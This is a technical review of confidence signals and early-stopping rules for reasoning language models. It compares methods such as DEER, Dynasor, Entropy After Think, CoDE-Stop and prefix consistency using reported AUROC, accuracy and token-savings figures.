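Fu and colleagues argue that averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide a local breakdown. Suppose confidence in a 20,000-token trace averages 8 over one stretch of 1,000 tokens and 15 everywhere else. The whole-trace average is 14.65, while the lowest 1,000-token window averages 8. They also propose tail confidence, which covers only the end of the trace, because the last steps determine the answer and, in their experience, reasoning often gets worse toward the end of long traces. Software can compute window confidence while the model is still writing and use it to stop a trace early.

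An older signal, response probability, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of only the tokens that the software picked. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

### Answers, ratings and repeated attempts

Other signals require the model to write something extra, such as a probe answer partway through its reasoning. The probability of that answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model writes 408 digit by digit with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, the result is 0.94. Using the geometric mean instead avoids penalizing long answers. Both numbers measure how strongly the reasoning so far favors one answer, which may be wrong.

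Stated confidence is a rating that the model writes in words or digits, such as "85" on a scale from 0 to 100. P(True) uses the probabilities behind such a rating. The software asks for a 1 if the answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and then calculates

P(True) = p("1") / (p("1") + p("0"))

With probabilities of 0.60 for "1" and 0.20 for "0", P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. P(True) is also easier to obtain reliably than stated confidence. When Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) asked five reasoning models for confidence ratings in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, the software failed to extract a number from 27% of the replies on the 100-point scale, often because the model wrote a comment first. P(True) was missing in only 0.01% of cases.

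A classifier trained on hidden states can estimate confidence without extra text. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes each token. Researchers collect them from many traces, label each trace right or wrong, and fit a formula that turns the numbers into a probability of being right. The simplest version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. This method requires access to the model's internals and questions with known answers.

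Agreement requires neither probabilities nor training. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) defines a trace's agreement score as the share of all sampled traces that end with the same answer. If 9 of 16 traces answer 408, each of those nine scores 9/16, or 0.56. Computing this requires generating all 16 traces. A wrong answer also scores high if many traces share it. Althoubi found that thinking makes wrong answers more likely to match, which suggests that reasoning models can also have this problem.

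### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so 80% of answers given 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average absolute difference between the confidence given to an answer and the share of answers at that confidence that are right (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*). A simpler measure, the overconfidence gap, is average confidence minus accuracy.

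The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong traces tend to score higher.

A signal can be good at one and useless at the other. Suppose a model gives ten answers and six are right.

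| Confidence given to right answers | Confidence given to wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The signal in the first row is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score, so it can't be used to rank them. The signal in the second row is badly overconfident but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Choosing among several traces requires good ranking, while stopping a trace when confidence passes, say, 95% requires that number to correspond to roughly the same chance of being correct on every question.

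Iwase and colleagues cite an experiment by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which the best-calibrated signal, a yes-or-no rating, improved voting the least. P(True), which was only moderately calibrated, improved it the most.

### Comparing traces of the same question

Many studies calculate AUROC over all traces from all questions. This pooled figure can be high even if the signal cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten traces and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A signal gives 0.9 to every trace of the easy question and 0.1 to every trace of the hard one. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong trace, the signal ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

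*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares AUROC for pairs of traces from the same question with AUROC for pairs from different questions. For one confidence signal, the logit gap (the difference between the model's raw scores for its leading tokens), AUROC is 0.583 for same-question pairs and 0.801 for different-question pairs. Since 99.05% of the pairs come from different questions, the pooled AUROC is 0.0095 × 0.583 + 0.9905 × 0.801 = 0.799. The different-question AUROC was higher in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and signal.

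*TrAC* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.734 for a classifier that received only the question, without a trace. Within a single question, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 because it gives every trace the same score. In the paper's main comparison, which is also pooled, self-certainty averaged 0.678 and agreement among eight traces reached 0.878.

Pooled figures are useful when someone has one answer to each of 1,000 questions and time to check only 100 of them. Recognizing hard questions helps that person find the answers most likely to be wrong, but it does not help a system choose among 16 answers to one question.

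Hidden-state classifiers also look weaker when tested within a question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew ten traces per question and tested its classifier on questions whose traces included both right and wrong answers. The classifier's within-question AUROC was well above chance on every dataset, but always lower than its AUROC on traces pooled across questions. Agreement among the traces' answers predicted correctness about as well and needs no training, so picking the trace with the highest classifier score gave nearly the same accuracy as majority voting.

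To support their choice of windows, Fu and colleagues plot the confidence of right and wrong traces for 30 contest problems, with 4,096 traces per problem. Tail confidence and the bottom 10% separate the two groups better than the whole-trace average does. But the plots mix all 30 problems, so here too some of the separation may come from easy problems having more confident traces.

### Cutting a trace and regenerating its end

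Iwase and colleagues measured AUROC within each question and averaged it over questions, which makes theirs the most useful comparison of signals for choosing among traces. They also propose a new signal, prefix consistency, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete trace and an answer.
2. The software deletes the last quarter of the text, including the answer.
3. The model continues from the cut and reaches an answer again.
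4. If the two answers match, that answer gets a score of 1. If they differ, each gets a score of ½.

The researchers tested five open-weight reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on AIME 2025, HMMT February 2026, BRUMO (a Brown University contest with 30 problems) and FrontierScience-Olympiad (100 science problems). They drew 128 traces per question, or 64 for Ministral3-14B.

When regenerating an answer, models repeated right answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On the science problems, gpt-oss-120b repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. The difference was smallest for Nemotron2-9B on the same problems (45.0% against 37.5%) and largest for Nemotron3-30B on BRUMO (75.6% against 15.3%). With a single regeneration, AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between the two rates, which gives 0.5 + 0.437/2 = 0.72 for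 gpt-oss-120b on the science problems.

The table gives the within-question AUROC for each model, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Signal | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Nemotron3-30B | Nemotron2-9B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Tail confidence | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
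| Bottom 10% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Prefix consistency ranked best in 15 of the 20 combinations. Tail confidence ranked best in two, both with gpt-oss-120b, and P(True) in three, all with Nemotron2-9B. The scores behind the averages varied somewhat between benchmarks. On gpt-oss-120b, for example, tail confidence scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

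On Ministral3-14B, tail confidence had an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.42 on every benchmark, so wrong traces usually had higher confidence than correct ones. This may be because a model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to its own repeated text, though Iwase and colleagues don't test this. Reversing the signal would turn an AUROC of 0.38 into 0.62, but a user would first need questions with known answers to learn that the signal is inverted on this model. A method tested only on gpt-oss models could therefore make results worse on another model.

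The bottom-10% score did no better than the plain average, with a higher AUROC in only 4 of the 20 combinations. This is evidence against the idea that the least confident part of a trace best predicts whether its answer is correct.

Even at the best of these values, the confidence scores of right and wrong traces overlap a lot. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as two overlapping bell curves, with confident wrong traces and unconfident right ones in the shared region. If the curves have equal width, their centers are only about half a standard deviation apart at an AUROC of 0.65, and about 0.8 standard deviations apart at 0.72.

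Prefix consistency partly measures ordinary agreement. If the software cut a trace at its beginning, the new trace would be an independent attempt, and common answers would reappear more often than rare ones. The signal does not depend on keeping most of the original reasoning. When Iwase and colleagues cut gpt-oss-20b's traces earlier, keeping only the first quarter, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.78 on AIME and fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on the science problems.

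But agreement alone cannot correct a majority vote, because giving popular answers extra weight leaves the most popular one in front. To beat a vote over many traces, the signal has to contain something else. Iwase and colleagues prove when it does for a question with only one possible wrong answer. Let r be the rate at which right answers reappear and w the rate for wrong ones. With enough traces, the weighted vote picks the right answer if the model's pass@1 on that question is above

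w / (r + w)

Ordinary voting needs a pass@1 above 50%. If regeneration were independent of the original trace, r would equal pass@1 and w would equal 1 minus pass@1, and the formula would also give 50%. The average rates for gpt-oss-120b on the science problems give a threshold of 22.3 / (66.0 + 22.3), or 25%. That figure is too low for hard questions, because right answers reappear less often on them.

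The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of majority voting and voting weighted by prefix consistency. Each method could generate up to 1 million tokens per question, including the regenerated text. In the weighted vote, an answer that appeared both before and after the cut counted four times as much as one that appeared once.

| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 |
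|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.5 → 50.4 | 74.5 → 76.4 | 90.1 → 92.2 | 82.1 → 83.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.3 → 53.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 89.6 → 90.1 | 92.2 → 93.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 46.8 → 48.6 | 77.7 → 78.7 | 96.6 → 96.3 | 92.8 → 95.9 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 20.3 → 20.1 | 47.5 → 48.4 | 73.1 → 73.0 | 73.6 → 74.1 |
| Ministral3-14B | 14.1 → 17.0 | 44.0 → 44.0 | 53.5 → 59.5 | 69.1 → 71.9 |

Accuracy rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons, typically by about one point. Weighting by tail confidence gave smaller gains for gpt-oss-120b and slightly reduced Ministral3-14B's accuracy on all four benchmarks. Iwase and colleagues report margins of error of at most 0.4 points, but these cover only the random choice of traces from a fixed collection. On the 30-problem contests, solving one more problem raises accuracy by about 3 points.

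In the paper, prefix consistency matched the accuracy of large majority votes with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. The saving depends heavily on the accuracy target. For gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, single attempts are right 33.8% of the time and a very large majority vote is right 50.0% of the time. Majority voting needs 107,000 tokens per question to achieve 90% of that gain and 2.5 million to achieve 99% of it, a difference of only 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. Prefix consistency needs about half as many tokens for the first target and a twentieth as many for the second, which is where the 21-fold saving comes from.

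The token counts also exclude the computation needed to reprocess the kept part of a trace. The method requires a visible trace that software can cut and continue, which many commercial services don't provide.

Bahuguna found no comparable signal in the final answer alone. In small non-reasoning models, the margin between the leading answer token and its alternatives did not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Bahuguna suggests that the useful information lies in which chain of thought the model wrote, and that its confidence in the answer token may then be equally high whatever that chain concluded. Neither study tested regeneration on the non-reasoning models, so the difference in results could also come from the models.

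### How confidence changes as a trace grows

A model usually becomes more confident in an answer as it reasons toward it, but this happens with wrong answers too. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B gave to its eventual answer at each point in its reasoning. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, this probability increased by almost the same amount in traces that ended right and traces that ended wrong, so the increase did not indicate that an answer was right. The curves show only the increase, so the probability may still have started higher for right answers.

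Hiremath and Hiremath propose an explanation they call hypothesis lock-in, in which the model settles on an answer early and builds each later token on the text before it. As consistent reasoning accumulates, the answer looks better supported without becoming more likely to be right. The strict form of this explanation is too strong, since Zhou, Rong and Lin found that a small model usually recovered from a wrong claim inserted into its trace. Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment adds little evidence. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small non-reasoning model, and report calibration errors of 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 as the reasoning budget grew from about 128 to 2,048 tokens. They also report an overconfidence gap above 0.25 at every budget. Calibration error cannot be smaller than the overconfidence gap, so at least one set of figures is wrong.

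The effect of longer thinking on calibration depends on how it changes both confidence and accuracy. If it raises average confidence from 70% to 90% and accuracy from 60% to 88%, overconfidence shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2. If accuracy stays at 60%, overconfidence grows to 30 points.

Experiments have found that stated confidence can become better or worse calibrated as a model thinks. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that models of about 32 billion parameters became better calibrated as they thought, but forcing them to think longer did not reliably improve calibration further. Similarly, extra thinking improves accuracy most before the point where the model would stop on its own.

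*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was worse calibrated when it thought before answering. The model had to predict how much confidence human experts had expressed in statements about climate science and the causes of cancer. On the climate statements, its average estimate was 6 points too high without thinking and 21.3 points too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer statements, the error grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points with a budget of 320 tokens. These budgets are very small, and the task is to match an expert's judgment, so the result may not apply to a model's confidence in its own solution to a problem.

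*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort setting. From low to high effort, calibration error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so the models became somewhat more confident in their wrong answers. The selection leaves out questions where more thinking corrected the mistake, and including them would lower the overall calibration error.

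*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that when models ended their own reasoning, longer traces on difficult science questions had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Harder questions probably caused the extra length as well as the lower accuracy and confidence. Beyond 10,000 tokens, calibration error rose modestly for small models but remained lower for DeepSeek-R1, whose stated confidence fell more.

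Liu and colleagues found that token confidence near the end of a reasoning trace generally distinguished correct traces from incorrect ones best. They compared 64-token windows along traces from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks. They also measured AUROC, which shows how well confidence ranks correct traces above incorrect ones. Averaging confidence over a longer tail raised the AUROC at first, but then it leveled off or fell. A small neural network given the confidence values in order did better than the average at every length.

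Their AUROC appears to pool answers from different questions, so it may partly measure question difficulty. But Iwase and colleagues also found the end of the trace more informative when they compared answers to the same question. Tail confidence had a higher AUROC than the whole-trace average in 18 of 20 combinations. This is inconvenient for early stopping, because the most informative tokens come when little thinking is left to save.

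## Rules for stopping one reasoning trace early

Confidence is most informative at the end of a trace, and a stopping rule has to act before then. But the rule only has to predict whether more thinking would improve the answer, not whether the current answer is right. If a model is wrong after 5,000 tokens and would still be wrong after 20,000, stopping it early doesn't reduce accuracy.

### The stopping loop

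Most stopping rules repeat the same steps:

1. The model writes its trace until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the word "Wait", the end of a paragraph or every 64th token.
2. The software reads a confidence signal. Many rules take it from a probe answer, which the model writes after a prompt such as "The final answer is".
3. The software compares the signal with a threshold.
4. If the signal passes, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model answers. Otherwise the software deletes the probe answer, and the model continues from the checkpoint.

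Suppose the right answer to a question is 42 and the model would stop by itself after 6,000 tokens. The software checks it at each "Wait", and every probe answer uses 20 tokens. (All the figures are invented.)

| Tokens so far | Probe answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 1,700 | 40 | 0.91 |
| 2,600 | 42 | 0.88 |
| 3,400 | 42 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the software stops the trace at 3,400 tokens, and the model answers 42. The four probe answers bring the total to 3,480 tokens, a saving of 42%. With a threshold of 0.90, the software would have stopped at 1,700 tokens with the wrong answer.

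Frequent checks can use up much of the saving. If the software prompted the model for a probe answer every 64 tokens, it would make 53 checks by token 3,400. These would use 1,060 tokens and reduce the saving to 26%. If confidence never passed the threshold, 93 checks would add 1,860 tokens, making the total 31% higher than with no stopping rule.

### DEER: stopping on a confident probe answer

DEER asks for a probe answer whenever the model is about to write "Wait". Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, and many later papers compare their own rules with it. The software replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer and records the probability of the most probable token at each position of the probe answer. Confidence is the average of these probabilities:

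C = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

If the model writes 408 digit by digit with probabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, C is 0.98. This is above the usual threshold of 0.95, so the software closes the thinking block. If C is too low, the software restores "Wait" and the model continues.

The table gives results for four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models based on Qwen. Each cell shows accuracy in percent without and with DEER, followed by the change in output length.

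| Model size | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 89.2 → 88.6 (−54%) | 87.5 → 87.5 (−25%) | 48.5 → 59.1 (−41%) | 56.7 → 63.3 (−34%) |
| 14B | 86.0 → 87.0 (−43%) | 82.5 → 77.5 (−49%) | 52.0 → 52.5 (−41%) | 50.0 → 60.0 (−42%) |
| 7B | 86.0 → 87.4 (−44%) | 70.0 → 82.5 (−35%) | 24.8 → 27.3 (−34%) | 26.7 → 33.3 (−15%) |
| 1.5B | 68.4 → 73.2 (−49%) | 42.5 → 47.5 (−28%) | 5.6 → 6.6 (−33%) | 20.0 → 20.0 (−21%) |

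DEER shortened the outputs in every case. The gains in accuracy are less convincing, because they come from single runs at temperature zero, and AMC and AIME have only 40 and 30 problems. The baseline scores also look too low. The smallest model got 5.6% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%, so most of its traces probably ended without a usable answer. Yang and colleagues show one trace in which the model kept checking its work and never gave a final answer. DEER can raise accuracy just by making the model answer before this happens.

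A later test supports this explanation. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) also made the model answer when a normal trace reached the token limit, in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*. With that rule in place, DEER lowered average accuracy on all four models they tested, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. They used different models and a limit about twice as high, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

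Yang and colleagues measured length by counting the words in the final output, which leaves out discarded probe answers. They also measured running time on MATH-500 and AMC, and DEER cut it by more than 40%, so the probes evidently take little time for short mathematical answers.

The choice of checkpoint word affects both accuracy and savings. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6% accuracy with a 31% saving when checked at "Alternatively", compared with 69.3% and 43% at "Wait". "Alternatively" appears less often, so the model reasons for longer between checks and has fewer chances to stop too soon. On AIME, "Wait" divided the average trace into 56 pieces and "Alternatively" into 12.

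DEER's confidence score can be too high on programming tasks, because most tokens in a program are easy to predict and raise the average even when the few that matter are uncertain. If 95 tokens in a 100-token program have a probability of 1 and five have a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.975, high enough to stop. Yang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.97 for programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, outputs became 63% shorter and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. On the larger BigCodeBench, outputs became 67% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

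Some models also keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking token. QwQ-32B sometimes did this, and with DEER it made three more errors while generating 24% less text.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues) covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, and reports average savings of 19.1% to 80.1% with accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%. A summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes describes a more cautious variant, DEER-Pro, which collects several probe answers using differently worded prompts. Its score is the average confidence in those answers minus the average deviation from that average. For example, confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 average 0.96 and deviate from it by 0.03 on average, so the score is 0.93 and the model keeps thinking.

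### Stopping when successive answers agree

Dynasor stops a trace when the probe answers stop changing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. Every 64 tokens, the software appends a sentence announcing that the model has suddenly found the answer, and the model fills it in. The software then looks at the last w probe answers and calculates

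agreement = (number that match the latest answer) / w

If the last five answers are 36, 40, 42, 42 and 42, agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. The trace stops when agreement reaches a chosen threshold. The software ignores any probe answer that contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm".

On AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, Dynasor used 11% to 29% fewer tokens at equal accuracy with distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the tenth of problems where it saved most, it cut tokens by 34% on AIME and 53% on MATH-500. The paper also reports up to 50% less computation, but that figure is for methods that generate several reasoning paths.

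Fu and colleagues also prove that, after enough consecutive matching probe answers, stopping rarely changes the answer the model would have given. The proof assumes that the model's answers eventually settle into a stable distribution. The run of matches must be long enough to detect this, because a short run early in a trace may be only temporary agreement. The result doesn't cover correctness, so if the full trace would have ended with a wrong answer, stopping early will usually give the same wrong answer.

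*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports 736 traces in which three probe answers agreed on something other than the model's final answer. Of these traces, 620 (84%) ended with the right answer, so stopping at that agreement would have made them wrong. The count leaves out traces whose early answer never changed, so 84% is not the rule's overall error rate. In the first tenth of the traces, two differently worded prompts produced different probe answers 54% of the time. An early answer therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt, which is a problem for DEER as well.

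Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, used a simpler agreement rule. They inserted the end-of-thinking token after every sentence, asked for an answer, and stopped when ten answers in a row were the same. The table shows percent accuracy without and with the rule, then the change in tokens. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine.

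| Model | Natural Questions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6 → 12.4 (−29%) | 81.0 → 81.0 (−6%) | 91.0 → 67.0 (−67%) | 56.7 → 13.3 (−87%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35.0 → 38.4 (−37%) | 89.4 → 87.6 (−18%) | 91.0 → 55.0 (−75%) | 73.3 → 13.3 (−82%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 20.6 → 22.4 (−21%) | 78.6 → 69.2 (−20%) | 79.0 → 56.0 (−58%) | 40.0 → 16.7 (−81%) |
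| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 50.4 → 54.4 (−34%) | 90.6 → 86.2 (−19%) | 91.0 → 65.0 (−63%) | 56.7 → 16.7 (−74%) |
| QwQ-32B | 41.6 → 43.0 (−45%) | 96.8 → 89.0 (−55%) | 98.0 → 59.0 (−77%) | 76.7 → 20.0 (−81%) |

This rule achieves the "little or no accuracy drop" claimed in the abstract only on Natural Questions. On harder problems it removes most of the benefit of thinking, because the model may keep its first guess for ten sentences while it restates the problem and sets up equations.

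Liu and Wang also tried raising the score of the end-of-thinking token to make the model more likely to stop reasoning. The effect varied widely between models. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 91% to 68%, while QwQ-32B's fell by two points with no tokens saved.

### Entropy After Think: reading one token

A probe answer may take 20 tokens, but its first token contains much of the information. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) use only that token in their method, Entropy After Think (EAT). After each paragraph of reasoning, the software temporarily adds the end-of-thinking token and "Final answer:", then calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. This takes about as much compute as generating one token.

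The rule stops the trace when the entropy has stopped changing. To detect this, the software keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, both starting at zero. After each new entropy value E, it updates them:

M ← 0.8 M + 0.2 E

V ← 0.8 V + 0.2 (E − M)²

After n paragraphs, it divides V by 1 − 0.8ⁿ to correct for V starting at zero, and stops if the result is below a threshold.

Although the rule measures change, it also stops sooner when entropy is low. If E is constant from the start, the corrected variance is 0.8ⁿ⁺¹ × E². With a threshold of 0.001, a constant entropy of 0.1 stops the trace after 10 paragraphs, while a constant entropy of 1 stops it after 30. The rule therefore gives a steadily unsure model more time, but still stops it eventually.

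On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens than a method that gives every question the same token limit, without losing accuracy. The saving comes from adapting the limit to each question. On MATH-500, EAT did about as well as DEER's confidence score calculated from five tokens, with a fifth of the compute.

EAT also works when one model processes another's trace. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to determine when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a demonstration on three AIME questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a local computer monitored Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking text was available without token probabilities. Stopping early saved at least a minute per question.

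The GPQA-Diamond results cover only questions that the model eventually answered correctly in more than 80% of attempts. On many of the others, the entropy never settled and the model used all 10,000 tokens it was allowed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of stopping when a model is stable or confident. Such a rule saves little on questions the model can't solve, which often use the most tokens.

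### CoDE-Stop: giving up on unproductive traces

Hosseini and colleagues designed CoDE-Stop to also end traces that are unlikely to reach a correct answer. DEER can't stop a wrong trace if the model never becomes confident. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-4B averaged about 12,000 tokens when it was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong.

CoDE-Stop generates a probe answer at each "Wait" and has two conditions for stopping. The first is high confidence, with a threshold of 0.925 at the first checkpoint and 0.95 after that, which makes this condition almost identical to DEER.

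The second condition is a high degeneration score, which counts checkpoints with low or falling confidence. If cᵢ is the confidence at checkpoint i, the checkpoint counts as unstable when

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

The left side is what confidence would be at the next checkpoint if it kept changing by the same amount. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 gives 0.4 and counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 gives 0.6 and does not. Each unstable checkpoint then adds

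log(Tₖ / Tᵢ) + 1

to the score, where Tᵢ is the number of tokens at that checkpoint and Tₖ the number now. Suppose checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens are all unstable. At 8,000 tokens they contribute 3.08, 2.39, 1.69 and 1, for a total of 8.16. Early instability counts most, and its weight grows as the trace gets longer.

The next table compares the results of CoDE-Stop and the rules above, averaged over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the average number of tokens per trace, including probe answers.

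| Rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Nemotron-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 78.4 (8,344) | 83.3 (7,532) | 66.0 (7,514) | 73.2 (5,729) |
| DEER | 77.4 (6,294) | 79.6 (4,684) | 64.2 (6,292) | 72.0 (4,830) |
| EAT | 73.6 (6,777) | 78.5 (6,293) | 62.5 (6,824) | 70.5 (5,417) |
| Answer convergence | 51.1 (3,191) | 61.9 (3,419) | 51.0 (4,170) | 53.7 (2,399) |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9 (5,960) | 78.1 (4,287) | 63.3 (5,848) | 71.3 (4,622) |

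By these totals, CoDE-Stop saves 19% to 43% of tokens and loses 1.5 to 5.2 points of accuracy. Compared with DEER, it saves another 4% to 8% and loses another 0.5 to 1.5 points. A user could probably get a similar result by lowering DEER's threshold slightly, so the table doesn't show that CoDE-Stop is better.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell much more than the averages suggest, from 65.2% with full traces to 56.0% with DEER and 54.2% with CoDE-Stop. Both rules cut its tokens by more than half. A probe answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the model can be very confident in the wrong one.

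Much of the degeneration score's effect comes from trace length. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to always sum to one, so that the score no longer grew with trace length, almost all the savings disappeared. Adding a fixed limit of 40 checkpoints to DEER also shortened wrong traces, though less than CoDE-Stop did at the same accuracy.

The right threshold for the degeneration score depends on how long traces usually are. The researchers tuned it on 40 AMC problems and then adjusted it to the average trace length on each benchmark. Someone running a service for all kinds of questions wouldn't know which average to use.

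Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence separates right traces from wrong ones better at early checkpoints than at late ones. Iwase and colleagues found the opposite when they compared traces of the same question. The results probably differ because early confidence mainly reflects how easy the question is. It can still help to decide when to give up.

### Trained detectors

A classifier on the model's hidden states can replace the probe answer. The model computes these states anyway, so each check adds little computation once the classifier is trained. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a classifier that estimates whether each intermediate answer is correct, and stopped at the first answer whose estimate passed a threshold.

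Liu and Wang trained a small neural network to recognize the point after which the model's answer no longer changes. Training it doesn't require an answer key, because the target is the model's own final answer. The network cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 44% on GSM8K, lowering accuracy from 96.8% to 96.6%, and by 32% on MATH-500, lowering accuracy from 98% to 93%. It did far better than their agreement rule, but it had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks. They did not test it on AIME, which has too few problems to train on.

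LYNX uses a single mathematical training set for every benchmark. Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, built it as follows:

1. A model solves training problems, and the software marks every "hmm", "wait" and "alternatively" in its traces.
2. At each mark, the software cuts the trace and makes the model answer. The mark gets the label 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the hidden states of three layers.
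4. In use, the network checks each new "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", and the software stops the trace if the predicted chance of a right answer is high enough.

The researchers tested LYNX on three models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it used 40% to 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K with equal or better accuracy, and more than 50% fewer on AIME 2024 with the same accuracy as full traces. On MATH-500, it used 35% to 60% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by up to 12 points. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it used up to 70% fewer tokens, so the classifier can transfer beyond mathematics.

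Akgül and colleagues also claim a statistical guarantee that the formulas in their paper do not provide. If the user picks a 90% confidence level, for example, the share of wrong early answers should stay near 10%. But the formulas set the threshold using only checkpoints where stopping gave a right answer, so that 90% of those score above it, and they don't limit how many of the other checkpoints do. If 90 of 100 good checkpoints and 50 of 100 bad ones scored above the threshold, 36% of the stops would be wrong. In these formulas, a higher confidence level also makes the model stop more often, although the researchers describe it as more cautious.

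*TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a detector to recognize where the model's final answer first appears in the trace. *Thought Calibration* (2025) also uses classifiers on hidden states, but its guarantee does limit the error rate. The user chooses a tolerated error rate, say 10%, and a level of certainty, say 95%. The software tries thresholds on held-out questions, from strict to loose, and keeps the loosest one that passes a statistical test. With 300 questions, a threshold passes if it produces at most 21 errors, because a rule with a true error rate above 10% would do that well less than 5% of the time.

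That guarantee applies to the average over new questions of the same kind. Any particular answer can still be wrong, and the guarantee no longer holds if the kind of question changes. An "error" may also mean only that the early answer differs from the one the full trace would have given. *Thought Calibration* reports savings of up to 60% on questions like those used for training and up to 20% on other kinds.

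### How early models settle on an answer

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models often settle on an answer well before they finish writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, a classifier read a model's hidden states on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Stopping when the classifier was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy, so a model that normally gets 90% right would get 87.3%.

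In the second study, the commitment boundary is the point at which a model settles on its answer. Stopping there saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy, while a more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. A model that normally gets 80% right would get 71.2% with the first setting and 78.4% with the second.

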